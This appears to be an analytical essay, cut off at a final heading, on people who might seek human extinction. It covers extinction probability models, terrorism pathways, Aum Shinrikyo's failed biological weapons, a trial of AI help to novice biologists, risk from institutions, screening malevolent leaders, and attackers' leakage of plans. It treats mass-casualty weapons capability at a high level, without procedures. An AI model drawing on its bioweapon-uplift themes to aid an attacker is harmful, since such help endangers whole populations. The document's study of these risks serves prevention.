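These answers are alarming, but they are weak evidence about omnicide. The fanatics in this research divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and they want their own side to win. Punishing people forever also requires keeping them in existence. According to the research itself, surveys may overstate fanaticism, because claiming to support violence is easy, or understate it, because people hide views that others condemn.

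Research on personality has the same limitation. According to *What is malevolence?*, at least about 2% of people meet the criteria for psychopathy, and a similar share meet those for narcissistic personality disorder. Over 16% of more than 37,000 survey respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", but that is very different from wanting everyone dead. Two per cent of the world's population is 160 million people. If there were 80 omnicidal people, all of them psychopaths, they would make up one in two million psychopaths.

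Asking people directly whether they would press a doomsday button would not help much, because their answers have no consequences. If one respondent in 1,000 said yes as a joke or by mistake, a survey of the whole world would record eight million false yes answers alongside the 80 real ones.

### Which types are rarest?

Without a rate for any type, we can only compare them by what each requires a person to believe and by the few known cases. From most common to rarest, the likeliest order is:

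1. People who would destroy a city or cripple civilisation but don't want human extinction.
2. Individuals who would kill everyone for private reasons, such as despair, hatred or a delusion.
3. Individuals who would kill everyone because of a doctrine about suffering, nature or the end of the world.
4. Organised groups that want everyone dead, including their own members.

The first and last places on this list are fairly secure. People who wanted destruction with survivors come first because many examples are known. Groups come last because several people have to share the aim and keep to it, and no closely studied sect has clearly done so.

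The order of the middle two is much less certain. Private reasons probably come first, as Torres suspected. But nobody knows how many of the 12,000 or so members of the Reddit forum r/Efilism would have pressed a button that painlessly ended all life. If only one in 150 would have, the forum contained 80 such people. A rate of one in 100 million predicts the same number for the entire world.

Among people who would end humanity because of a doctrine, those who want to end suffering are probably the most numerous, because most radical environmentalists and apocalyptic believers either reject killing or expect some people to survive. This ranking is based on a handful of cases, and one new movement could overturn it.

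The order may also depend on how long an attack takes. A changeable wish like Harris's might be enough for someone who only had to press a button, but a plot that took years would require a more stable motive. People with a doctrine may be better at sustaining one than people acting out of rage or despair.

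## Could a small group or a single person kill everyone?

A small group or a single person probably could not kill everyone with any weapon that exists today. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though they think it theoretically possible. A small group could certainly kill a great many people, but killing everyone is much harder. Most of what researchers know about terrorists and their weapons concerns attacks that would leave survivors.

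### Mass death and extinction

Humanity has survived very deadly disasters. According to Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous people there. One team of scientists estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would still leave about three billion alive. Another team expects that such a war would produce less soot and have milder effects.

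A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every kind of place where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this alone, though he thinks disease might contribute to extinction alongside other causes.

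Omnicide is unusually hard to achieve because it requires killing everyone. Someone who wants revenge on a city may be satisfied with a fraction of the deaths they planned, but an omnicidal actor who killed seven billion people would still have failed. The survivors would also be the hardest people to reach.

### How the chances multiply

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages and match each with a defence:

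1. A catastrophe starts, because prevention has failed.
2. It becomes global, because people's response has failed to contain it.
3. It reaches everyone, because humanity's resilience has failed and no viable group survives.

The probability of extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. The following numbers are invented to show how this works for an attack by a small group during some fixed period:

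| Situation | Starts (*c*) | Becomes global (*g*) | Reaches everyone (*e*) | Extinction (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Attacks are twice as likely | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The response is much weaker | 10% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| All three defences are weak | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 8 |

Under the starting assumptions, a serious attack is a real possibility but extinction is very unlikely. Showing that terrorists are likely to launch such an attack would therefore do little to show that extinction is likely.

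Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total. Cutting *e* from 1% to 0.5% therefore helps as much as cutting *c* from 10% to 5%, although the second cut is ten times larger in percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which probability they can halve most often. They expect that a large enough budget should be spread over all three defences.

The formula also helps explain why experts disagree so widely. If each starting value could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be anything from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20 million. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that two researchers consider extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 this century. Ord's figure includes accidents and government weapons, so his estimate for small groups alone must be lower.

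The values of *g* and *e* are also conditional on what has already happened. An attack that had overwhelmed the world's response would differ from an ordinary epidemic, so the history of natural disease may be a poor guide to whether anyone would survive it.

### Who would be left?

In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, a pandemic started by terrorists is a "cascading" risk, because it grows in many small steps, and a "vector" risk, because it spreads from person to person. Cascading risks usually give people some time to respond. Vector risks may not reach people who have no contact with the outside world, such as submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a well-stocked shelter.

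Geography also makes it harder to kill everyone. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that isolation and self-sufficiency in food are among the most common advantages. It also finds that no place on Earth is resilient against every kind of catastrophe, though a refuge from a single attack has to withstand only the catastrophe that attack causes. Survivors would still have to last beyond the first year, and even Australia, which is resilient in the widest range of scenarios, relies on trade and international cooperation.

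An omnicidal actor might try to close off these refuges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for cases in which someone deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate their survival plans. This makes a person who wants no survivors more dangerous than one who starts the same pandemic by accident. But a small group would have to search the world for survivors after wrecking the transport it needed to do so, and its own members might already be dead.

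Extinction could also come slowly. If a catastrophe destroyed civilisation and the survivors never rebuilt it, a later disaster that a technological society could have averted might kill them. A small group that caused the first catastrophe could then be partly responsible for extinction without having killed everyone itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the likelihood that civilisation would never recover as an open question.

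### Existential attack

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists might cause existential harm. The most obvious is an existential attack, in which a group tries to kill everyone or bring down civilisation, either with its own weapons or by provoking others to use theirs.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use themselves on this scale, because disease can spread without further help from the attacker. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear bombs, so they would have to trick or provoke governments into a nuclear war. That would require a tense moment and leaders who reacted as the terrorists hoped. Even then, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the war would probably not cause extinction directly. Other possible means, such as an artificial superintelligence or self-replicating machines, did not exist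 when Kallenborn and Ackerman were writing.

Experts disagree about how soon biotechnology could make such an attack possible. Some think the threat is overblown because technical obstacles persist, while others regard dangerous misuse as close to certain as the techniques become easier and more widespread. A 2018 report by the US National Academies identified several bottlenecks but accepted that most or all could be overcome in time. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating one kind of synthetic organism, warning of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

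Kallenborn and Ackerman say that terrorists might be capable of wielding an "existential-level microbe" in the not-too-distant future, yet they conclude that the likelihood is extremely low in the near to medium term. These claims are in tension, though they can both be true if such a weapon becomes possible long before anyone who wants to use it can make one. Kallenborn and Ackerman give no dates or probabilities, so readers can't tell how long they expect that gap to last.

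### Existential spoilers

A terrorist could also help to end humanity by sabotaging the measures that protect it. Kallenborn and Ackerman call such an attack an existential spoiler. If a saboteur delayed a mission to deflect a large asteroid, everyone might die even though the saboteur had not directly hurt anyone. Other possible targets include peace talks between nuclear powers and safeguards on a dangerous AI.

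Some spoilers would require little money or skill, and the attackers might have no wish to end humanity. Radical environmentalists might sabotage a project to cool the planet because they thought it would harm nature. An ethnic nationalist group might disrupt peace talks because it hated the terms. But few ordinary terrorists have any reason to interfere with a mission to deflect an asteroid, so someone who did interfere would probably want the asteroid to hit.

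In an interview with his university, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Ackerman said that spoilers are much more plausible than a direct attack. This is convincing about what terrorists could carry out, but less convincing about what would cause extinction. A spoiler can only let through a danger that already exists. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the next century. Even a saboteur certain to defeat every deflection mission could not raise the chance of such an impact above that, and many impacts of this size would leave survivors.

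Spoilers are therefore most worrying when the underlying danger is both likely and urgent. Disrupting talks during a nuclear crisis could matter a great deal, but a disrupted climate summit matters little if governments can meet again a few weeks later.

### Systemic harm

In the remaining pathway, terrorists pursue some other aim and unintentionally leave humanity more exposed to extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways this could happen:

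- A biological attack might lead governments to restrict research so severely that scientists lack the tools to stop a later pandemic.
- A major attack might absorb the money and attention that governments would otherwise spend on other dangers.
- A government might overreact, for example by removing the safeguards from a powerful AI in order to hunt down the attackers.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real example of this kind of connection on a much smaller scale. In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion prevented aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The terrorists contributed to the collision without planning it, and it also required several other pieces of bad luck.

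Extinction by this route would need far more bad luck. An existential danger would have to arrive while governments were distracted or weakened, and their lack of preparation would have to make the difference between survival and extinction. Systemic harm is probably the easiest of the three pathways to start and the hardest to control, so it is of little use to someone who wants to kill everyone.

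The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument, says that each pathway requires either extremely capable terrorists or a rare combination of circumstances. The pathways compare roughly as follows:

| Pathway | Motive | Capability | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | A wish to kill everyone or destroy civilisation | Extraordinary scientific skill and resources | Less for a direct attack, more if governments must react in a certain way |
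| Existential spoiler | Often the same wish, but sometimes a narrower political aim | Often modest | An imminent danger and no time to repair the damage |
| Systemic harm | Any terrorist aim | Anything from a crude assassination to a nuclear bomb | Usually a great deal, especially after a small attack |

Kallenborn and Ackerman call their comparison preliminary. They also point out that nobody would be left to study a successful attack. Analysts therefore have to learn from failures, and a group that succeeded might look quite different from those that failed.

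### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme

Aum Shinrikyo's failure is the most informative. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the sect's biological weapons programme as the most extensive ever discovered outside a government. It draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research.

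Aum had advantages that few terrorist groups have. By 1995 it controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and it built its own production plants. The head of its biological programme had scientific training, and another senior member was a doctor.

About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the sect's most serious crimes, including murders and attacks with chemical and biological weapons. Ordinary members staffed the plants, probably often without knowing what they were making. This supports the suspicion that a leader can recruit people for one purpose and use them for another. The inner circle's crimes also suggest how a violent group can hold together during a long project, since each crime made the next one easier and anyone who thought of leaving was already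 guilty of earlier ones.

The sect managed its money and talent badly. Its leaders were fascinated by science fiction ideas, including plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. Members visited an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium. Bleek describes a pattern of short attention spans and little patience for technical problems.

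Aum turned to biological weapons after its humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election. Its first attacks that year harmed nobody, and the police did not notice them. That autumn, the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its weapons plants, but resumed work in 1992. Its attacks in 1993 also failed. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Several members accidentally exposed themselves to the sect's material and reported no ill effects.

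Aum switched from biological to chemical weapons and killed people with sarin, but the subway attack killed 13 of the roughly 5.7 billion people then alive. Aum's biological attacks failed at the first of the three stages. The sarin attack started a local catastrophe that never became global. The case therefore provides some evidence about *c*, the chance of starting a catastrophe, but almost none about *g* or *e*.

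The failures convinced Asahara that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek thinks the warnings were sincere, but agrees that the task is harder than people often suggest. He thinks another obstacle would probably have stopped Aum if it had overcome the one that did. But he also thinks Aum's incompetence mattered about as much as the difficulty of the work, so a better-organised group might do better.

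The study, published by the American think tank CNAS (2011), quotes a newspaper columnist who compared dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, where many chambers are harmless but some hold a bullet. This is a fair warning about mass-casualty terrorism, since Aum kept trying until it found a weapon that worked. But nothing in Aum's history shows that any of the weapons it pursued could have killed everyone.

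### Could one person do it alone?

A lone attacker has some advantages over a group like Aum, because no accomplice can lose heart or inform the police. Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and use biological weapons of the kind Aum wanted, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had acted alone, but he died before any trial and the case against him remains disputed.

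If the FBI was right, one expert with access to a specialised laboratory killed people with a biological weapon, which a rich sect had failed to do. That suggests expertise and access matter more than money or numbers. But it is little evidence that a single person could kill everyone, because a death toll of five, like one of 13, is very far from extinction.

A lone person is perhaps best placed to act as a spoiler. Someone inside a space agency might be able to sabotage a critical mission without the help of a large organisation. But they would have to be in the right job during an emergency that may not occur for thousands of years.

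### Does AI change the picture?

Ackerman told Stone in 2023 that a small group would need extreme leverage to destroy humanity, and that AI might provide it. He imagined terrorists hacking an AI that controlled nuclear weapons, or building a malevolent one themselves. He thought the second idea highly speculative, and said that an AI able to destroy humanity by itself might be five years away, or 50, or might never exist. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that if such a system needs a huge data centre, most groups would have to recruit an insider, whereas one that ran on a laptop would be much easier to obtain.

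A more immediate concern is that chatbots could teach people laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

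The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains this difference. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before they stopped. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and those with AI thought less of its help as the weeks went by.

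Modest gains on each task could in principle compound. If a plot required ten steps and AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all ten would rise almost 30-fold. The trial gives little sign of such compounding. The same model's estimate of the gain for completing all three core tasks was about 1.3-fold, no higher than for a typical single task. One possible reason is that people who could do one task could often do the others.

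The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and AI developers publish assessments of newer ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower of the company's two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns help with novel weapons. This is a company's judgement of its own product, and it need not contradict the trial. The model is newer, and a company deciding which safeguards to use has reason to be cautious before anyone has measured what novices can achieve with it.

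Neither result measures the risk of extinction. Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide their work, and nobody made or used a weapon. The trial therefore covers only part of what determines *c*. If AI raised *c* by a factor of 1.4 and changed nothing else, the 1 in 20,000 risk in the earlier example would become about 1 in 14,000. AI could also change *g*, for instance by helping scientists develop a vaccine sooner, but the trial was not designed to measure that.

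Help for experts may matter more than help for novices. No known disease has come close to killing everyone, so an omnicidal actor would probably need something new, and a novice who learned to repeat established laboratory work would still be far from creating it. CB-2 is therefore the more relevant of Anthropic's two levels. But a model could reach CB-2 by helping a skilled team make a new weapon that killed millions, and that would not show that someone could use the model to kill everyone.

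## Are powerful institutions more dangerous than omnicidal individuals?

Powerful institutions are probably more dangerous at present. A few governments and companies control most of the means of causing a global catastrophe, and no omnicidal individual is known to control any. Their leaders would not press a doomsday button, because these leaders want to go on governing or making money. Some scholars conclude that people who worry about omnicidal individuals are focusing on the wrong agents.

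### Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made this case in a 2021 article for BBC Future. He uses the term "agents of doom" for the organisations he says create most of the risk. In Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he describes them as "large, psychopathic corporations and groups" and names the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry. He denies that humanity as a whole creates these threats or that human nature explains them.

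Florian Jehn's March 2026 review, *Who shapes global risk*, restates the argument. At its strongest, it has five steps:

1. Causing a global catastrophe takes a lot of money, equipment and time.
2. Only a few organisations have all three.
3. They keep the profits from dangerous activities, while everyone shares the harm.
4. Any organisation that stopped would fall behind its rivals.
5. These organisations can hide the danger or mislead the public about it, so outsiders struggle to restrain them.

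The evidence for the second step is good. The United States and Russia own almost 90% of all nuclear weapons, and seven other countries own the rest. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Six countries hold 80% of fossil fuel reserves. Very few companies build the most powerful AI models. Jehn lists OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and could have added Google. As evidence for the fifth step, Jehn points out that fossil fuel companies knew about global warming for decades and paid for misinformation campaigns.

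An invented example shows how the third step works. Suppose a company can earn $10 billion from a project that has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost the world $1,000 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times the profit. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Shareholders can therefore expect to gain a lot from a project that is terrible for everyone else. The executives would also be risking their lives, but a one in 10,000 chance of death may not deter them, since American loggers run a greater risk every year for much less money.

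People who strongly prefer to survive could therefore still gamble with everyone's survival. In Torres's terms this would be error, not terror.

### What concentration does not show

Figures on concentration identify who could cause a catastrophe, but they don't measure how likely those actors are to do so. They can also mislead readers about who is responsible. Jehn attributes most carbon dioxide emissions to around 100 producers, but most of the carbon enters the air when their customers burn the fuel, so billions of people play some part.

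Jehn also suggests that the United States military may be the largest single contributor to global risk, because of its emissions, nuclear arsenal and work on autonomous weapons. These risks have no common scale on which to add them together. A fair total would also have to subtract any wars the military prevents, and experts on nuclear deterrence disagree about how many it prevents.

The argument is also stronger for global catastrophe than for extinction. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave billions of people alive, and most climate scientists do not expect warming to kill everyone. Someone who cares only about extinction could accept all five steps and still think that institutions, except possibly AI companies, pose little risk of it.

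Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, suggest that researchers might underrate institutions because millionaires and billionaires fund much of existential risk studies, and because the field's dominant approach fits the interests of elites who contribute to the risk. These influences may have affected which dangers the field studies, but they can't fully explain the interest in omnicidal individuals, since Torres, who began that work, is a prominent critic of the dominant approach.

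### The risk-chain model

Kemp's argument is about organisations that don't want a catastrophe. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compare weak and powerful actors who intend harm. They model a biological attack as a chain of steps from an actor's intent to the event, and the actor has to succeed at every step.

The model makes two main assumptions:

- An actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for actors with too little power, rises steeply around the level the step demands, and then flattens out near certainty.
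- Power follows a power-law distribution, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

In a simpler version with two groups, 10,000 weak actors each have a 1% chance of passing any given stage, and 10 strong actors each have a 50% chance. The expected number of successes in a group is the number of actors multiplied by each actor's chance of passing every stage.

| Stages | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors | Likelier source |
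|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | Weak, by 20 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | Strong, by 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.25 | Strong, by 125 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.625 | Strong, by 6,250 to 1 |

The weak actors outnumber the strong ones by a thousand to one. But a strong actor is 50 times as likely to pass each stage, so it is 2,500 times as likely to pass the first two, which more than makes up for the difference in numbers.

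The result would reverse if the chain were shorter or if its stages became easier for the weak actors. If only one stage remained, the weak actors would be the more likely source. If a new technology raised their chance of success at each of the four stages from 1% to 10% and did nothing for the strong actors, each weak actor would be 10,000 times as likely to complete the chain. The weak actors would then have one expected success in total, compared with 0.625 for the strong actors.

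*Who Should We Fear More* also considers stages of unequal difficulty, and finds that the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose three of the four stages became trivial for everyone, but a weak actor still had only a one in a million chance of passing the remaining one. The 10,000 weak actors would then have 0.01 expected successes, compared with 5 for the strong actors, who would still pass that stage half the time. A government could therefore do a lot to stop weak actors by keeping one stage very hard, provided nobody could find a way around it.

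The model identifies the most likely perpetrator if an attack happens, but it does not show that an attack is likely. It also assumes that the actors want to attack, including all ten strong actors in the example. Real governments rarely have a reason to start an epidemic that could reach their own people. If each of the ten had only a one in 1,000 chance of wanting to attack, the strong actors would have 0.000625 expected successes over four stages, still about six times the weak actors' total. If the chance were one in 10,000, the weak actors would be the more likely source.

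Omnicide involves more stages than a local attack, because the attacker must also spread the harm worldwide and reach the last survivors. These extra stages increase the advantage of strong actors. But people who run governments are probably less likely to want to kill everyone than to want to attack an enemy, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Insiders

Jehn interprets the model as showing that malicious actors are dangerous today mostly because of their positions inside institutions. This goes a little further than the model, which covers power from any source, but it fits what some terrorism experts fear. In CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point, Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that the most significant new risks of biological attack come largely from scientists with questionable motives, proxies backed by hostile states, and people who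 experiment irresponsibly.

Scientists with questionable motives fall between the two sides of the debate. They may have private reasons for an attack, like Torres's idiosyncratic actors, but an institution has given them training, equipment and legitimate access. In the four-stage example, an ordinary weak actor has a one in 100 million chance of success. A job that took the same person past three of the stages would raise the chance to one in 100. The Germanwings co-pilot was an insider of this kind, as was the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, if the FBI was right about who sent them.

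### Malevolent leaders

The most powerful insider is usually the person in charge. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are concerned with leaders whose personalities make them dangerous, whatever their stated aims. They use four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with an obsession with power or wealth
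- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
- psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt
- sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain

These traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people who score very highly on at least some of them. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

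Sorting people by these four traits picks out different individuals than the doomsday-button test does. A sadist needs victims and a narcissist needs admirers, so neither has an obvious reason to want everyone dead. A negative utilitarian moved by compassion might score low on all four and still press the button. Althaus and Baumann worry more about leaders who start wars, ignore warnings while developing powerful AI, or use advanced technology to rule forever. The last would be an existential catastrophe even if the population survived.

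The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. Several of the worst atrocities happened under leaders who seem to have had these traits. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. They still think personality plausibly matters too, at least in autocracies, because some leaders of fairly autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, used their power much more benignly. They are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders make wars and similar dangers more likely.

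### Screening people who seek power

Althaus and Baumann propose developing "manipulation-proof" tests of malevolence for people who seek very powerful positions, such as head of government or chief executive. They compare the tests to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators may interview a candidate's former spouses and review psychiatric records. Such intrusion would be unacceptable for an ordinary job but may be reasonable for positions with this much power.

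No such test exists yet, and each way of building one has problems. Clever candidates can lie on questionnaires and in interviews. Former colleagues are harder to fool, but a candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder still to cheat if they could detect, say, pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. But researchers would have to calibrate the scans on known psychopaths, many of whom are in prison because they were impulsive enough to get caught. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are ruthless but self-controlled, and these are the people researchers have studied least.

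Even a good test would make mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that the test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would catch 18 malevolent candidates, miss two, and wrongly flag 49 people. This error rate might be tolerable, because losing the chance to run a country is a much smaller harm than losing one's liberty. But a government could fake the results to label its opponents psychopaths. And some people would consider it unfair to exclude anyone who has done nothing wrong because of traits they can't change.

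The people most in need of testing may also be able to refuse it. Althaus and Baumann think widely trusted tests would have significantly reduced Hitler's, Stalin's and Mao's chances of gaining power. This is doubtful for Stalin and Mao, who rose through revolutionary parties that would hardly have let outsiders examine their leaders. The claim is more plausible for elected politicians and company executives, who have to win the confidence of voters or boards.

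Althaus and Baumann also support democracy, the separation of powers and measures to reduce political instability, though they note that many people already work on these. Unlike a test, these protections limit the damage a malevolent leader can do even if nobody has recognised the leader as malevolent. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, rates the problem as "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities for work on this problem than in its top priority areas.

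### What if the technology spreads?

Defenders of the agential approach can accept that institutions are the greater danger today. They reply, building on the agent-tool coupling described by Torres, that institutions may not keep control of the means to end humanity. Once many people have those means, the danger depends on whether anyone wants to use them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten institutions each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of accidentally causing a global catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 1%, and that there are 80 omnicidal people in the world. For those people to pose the same combined risk, each would need about a one in 8,000 chance of succeeding per year. There is no sign that anyone is close to that today. But a weapon that was cheap, easy to use and certain to work would raise their chances far above one in 8,000, while institutions would remain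 about as cautious as before.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* makes this case for biology. It attributes the rarity and low death toll of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The claim about motivation is the weak point, because bioterrorism might also be rare because few people want to commit it, in which case wider access would matter less. It is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, since people who lack the means rarely reveal whether they would have used them.

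GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI gives many more science graduates the ability to make a pathogen and plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. The expected result is 12,000 additional deaths a year. If the additional epidemics cause all of these deaths, each one kills about 1.4 million people on average.

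This would be a very serious increase in risk, but 1.4 million deaths is less than 0.02% of the world's population. The estimate rests on expert judgement and a few historical cases, and it assumes that AI will provide this much help. The estimate supports the view that wider access would make individuals more dangerous, but it doesn't show that they could kill everyone.

Jehn accepts that individuals may eventually gain access to some of these technologies, but doubts that an amateur laboratory or a lone genius would invent such a weapon. An AI company, a biosecurity facility or a defence firm is much more likely to invent it, and its investors may want to sell it. If so, institutions would be partly responsible even for an attack by an omnicidal individual.

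### Can the two approaches be combined?

In 2023 Torres proposed combining Kemp's approach with the study of omnicidal agents, arguing that humanity has to deal with both dangers to get through the century safely. Torres introduces Kemp's idea by asking who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened, which is a different question from the one behind the doomsday-button test.

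The two approaches address different questions. Kemp asks who creates the danger and profits from it, while the button test identifies people who would deliberately end humanity if they had the means. If a company knowingly released a dangerous technology and a lone attacker then used it to start a pandemic, Kemp would blame the company, Torres's earlier work would describe the attacker, and both accounts could be correct.

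Work on the risk from institutions and work on the risk from individuals still compete for money and attention, and Torres's proposal doesn't say how to divide them. Today's distribution of power favours spending more on restraining institutions. There are few of them, everyone knows where they are, and they largely decide how quickly dangerous technologies reach other people, so restraining them would also reduce the risk from individuals. But they are powerful enough to resist. Jehn describes a study by Nathan and Hyams (2022), who interviewed 16 people from government, civil society and business about global catastrophic risk. The interviewees thought governments too often react to disasters instead of preparing for them, and one health expert said that a government's first obligation is to its own citizens.

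Jehn's remedy is more democracy and less concentrated power. Democracy alone would not be enough, since democratic governments also build nuclear weapons. Decentralisation could make things worse if it meant giving more people access to the technology. An AI company that published a dangerous model for anyone to download would have less control over it, but omnicidal individuals could then use it too. But voters or their representatives can help decide whether to build a dangerous technology without gaining access to it.

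## Can omnicidal actors be identified before they act?

Some omnicidal actors can probably be identified before they act, mainly because people who plan violence tend to tell somebody or do something conspicuous. The evidence for this comes from mass shooters, terrorists and Aum Shinrikyo, few of whom wanted to kill everyone. Screening a whole population for omnicidal actors would almost certainly fail, because they are so rare that nearly everyone flagged would be harmless.

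### What each type leaves visible

A group has to recruit people, raise money, buy equipment and find somewhere to work, all of which bring it into contact with outsiders. Its members also quarrel and leave. Aum Shinrikyo attracted complaints from neighbours, and some of its former members were willing to talk.

A lone attacker has no accomplices to inform on them and may need to buy very little. They often give themselves away by what they say, though nobody believed Heemeyer's threats.

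Insiders may be the hardest to spot, because an employer has already given them access and their preparations can look like ordinary work. Their records may still contain warning signs. In 2011, a panel of experts reported on the psychiatric records of the man the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, and concluded that his history should have kept him out of his laboratory. The officials responsible for his clearance had not pursued that information.

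### How often attackers tell someone

Researchers call it "leakage" when an attacker reveals a plan to a third party. The Safe School Initiative and the FBI's study of active shooters measured it. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) measured it among lone-actor terrorists, and Peterson and colleagues (2021) measured it among mass public shooters in the United States.

| Study | Sample | How many disclosed |
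|---|---|---|
| Safe School Initiative, 2002 | 37 school attacks | Somebody else knew of the idea or plan in 81% |
| Gill and colleagues, 2014 | 119 lone-actor terrorists | 64% told family or friends what they intended |
| FBI, 2018 | 63 active shooters | 56% revealed their intent |
| Peterson and colleagues, 2021 | 170 mass public shooters | 46% revealed their plans |

The studies define disclosure differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Young attackers seem to disclose most often. In the FBI study, seven of the eight shooters under 18 did, compared with about half of the adults. In the school attacks, the people who knew beforehand were nearly always friends, schoolmates or siblings, and they rarely told an adult.

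When plotters tell others about a planned attack, someone who reports it can help prevent it. In 2021 the US Secret Service published a study of 67 averted school attack plots. Most were discovered because the plotters had talked about them, usually to other students.

These rates are probably too high for omnicidal actors. Many shooters want an audience, and some may hope to be stopped. A person who wanted to end humanity for the sake of a doctrine might want neither. But a plot to kill everyone would take much longer than a shooting, which would give the plotter more time to accidentally reveal it.

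### How Japanese police missed Aum Shinrikyo

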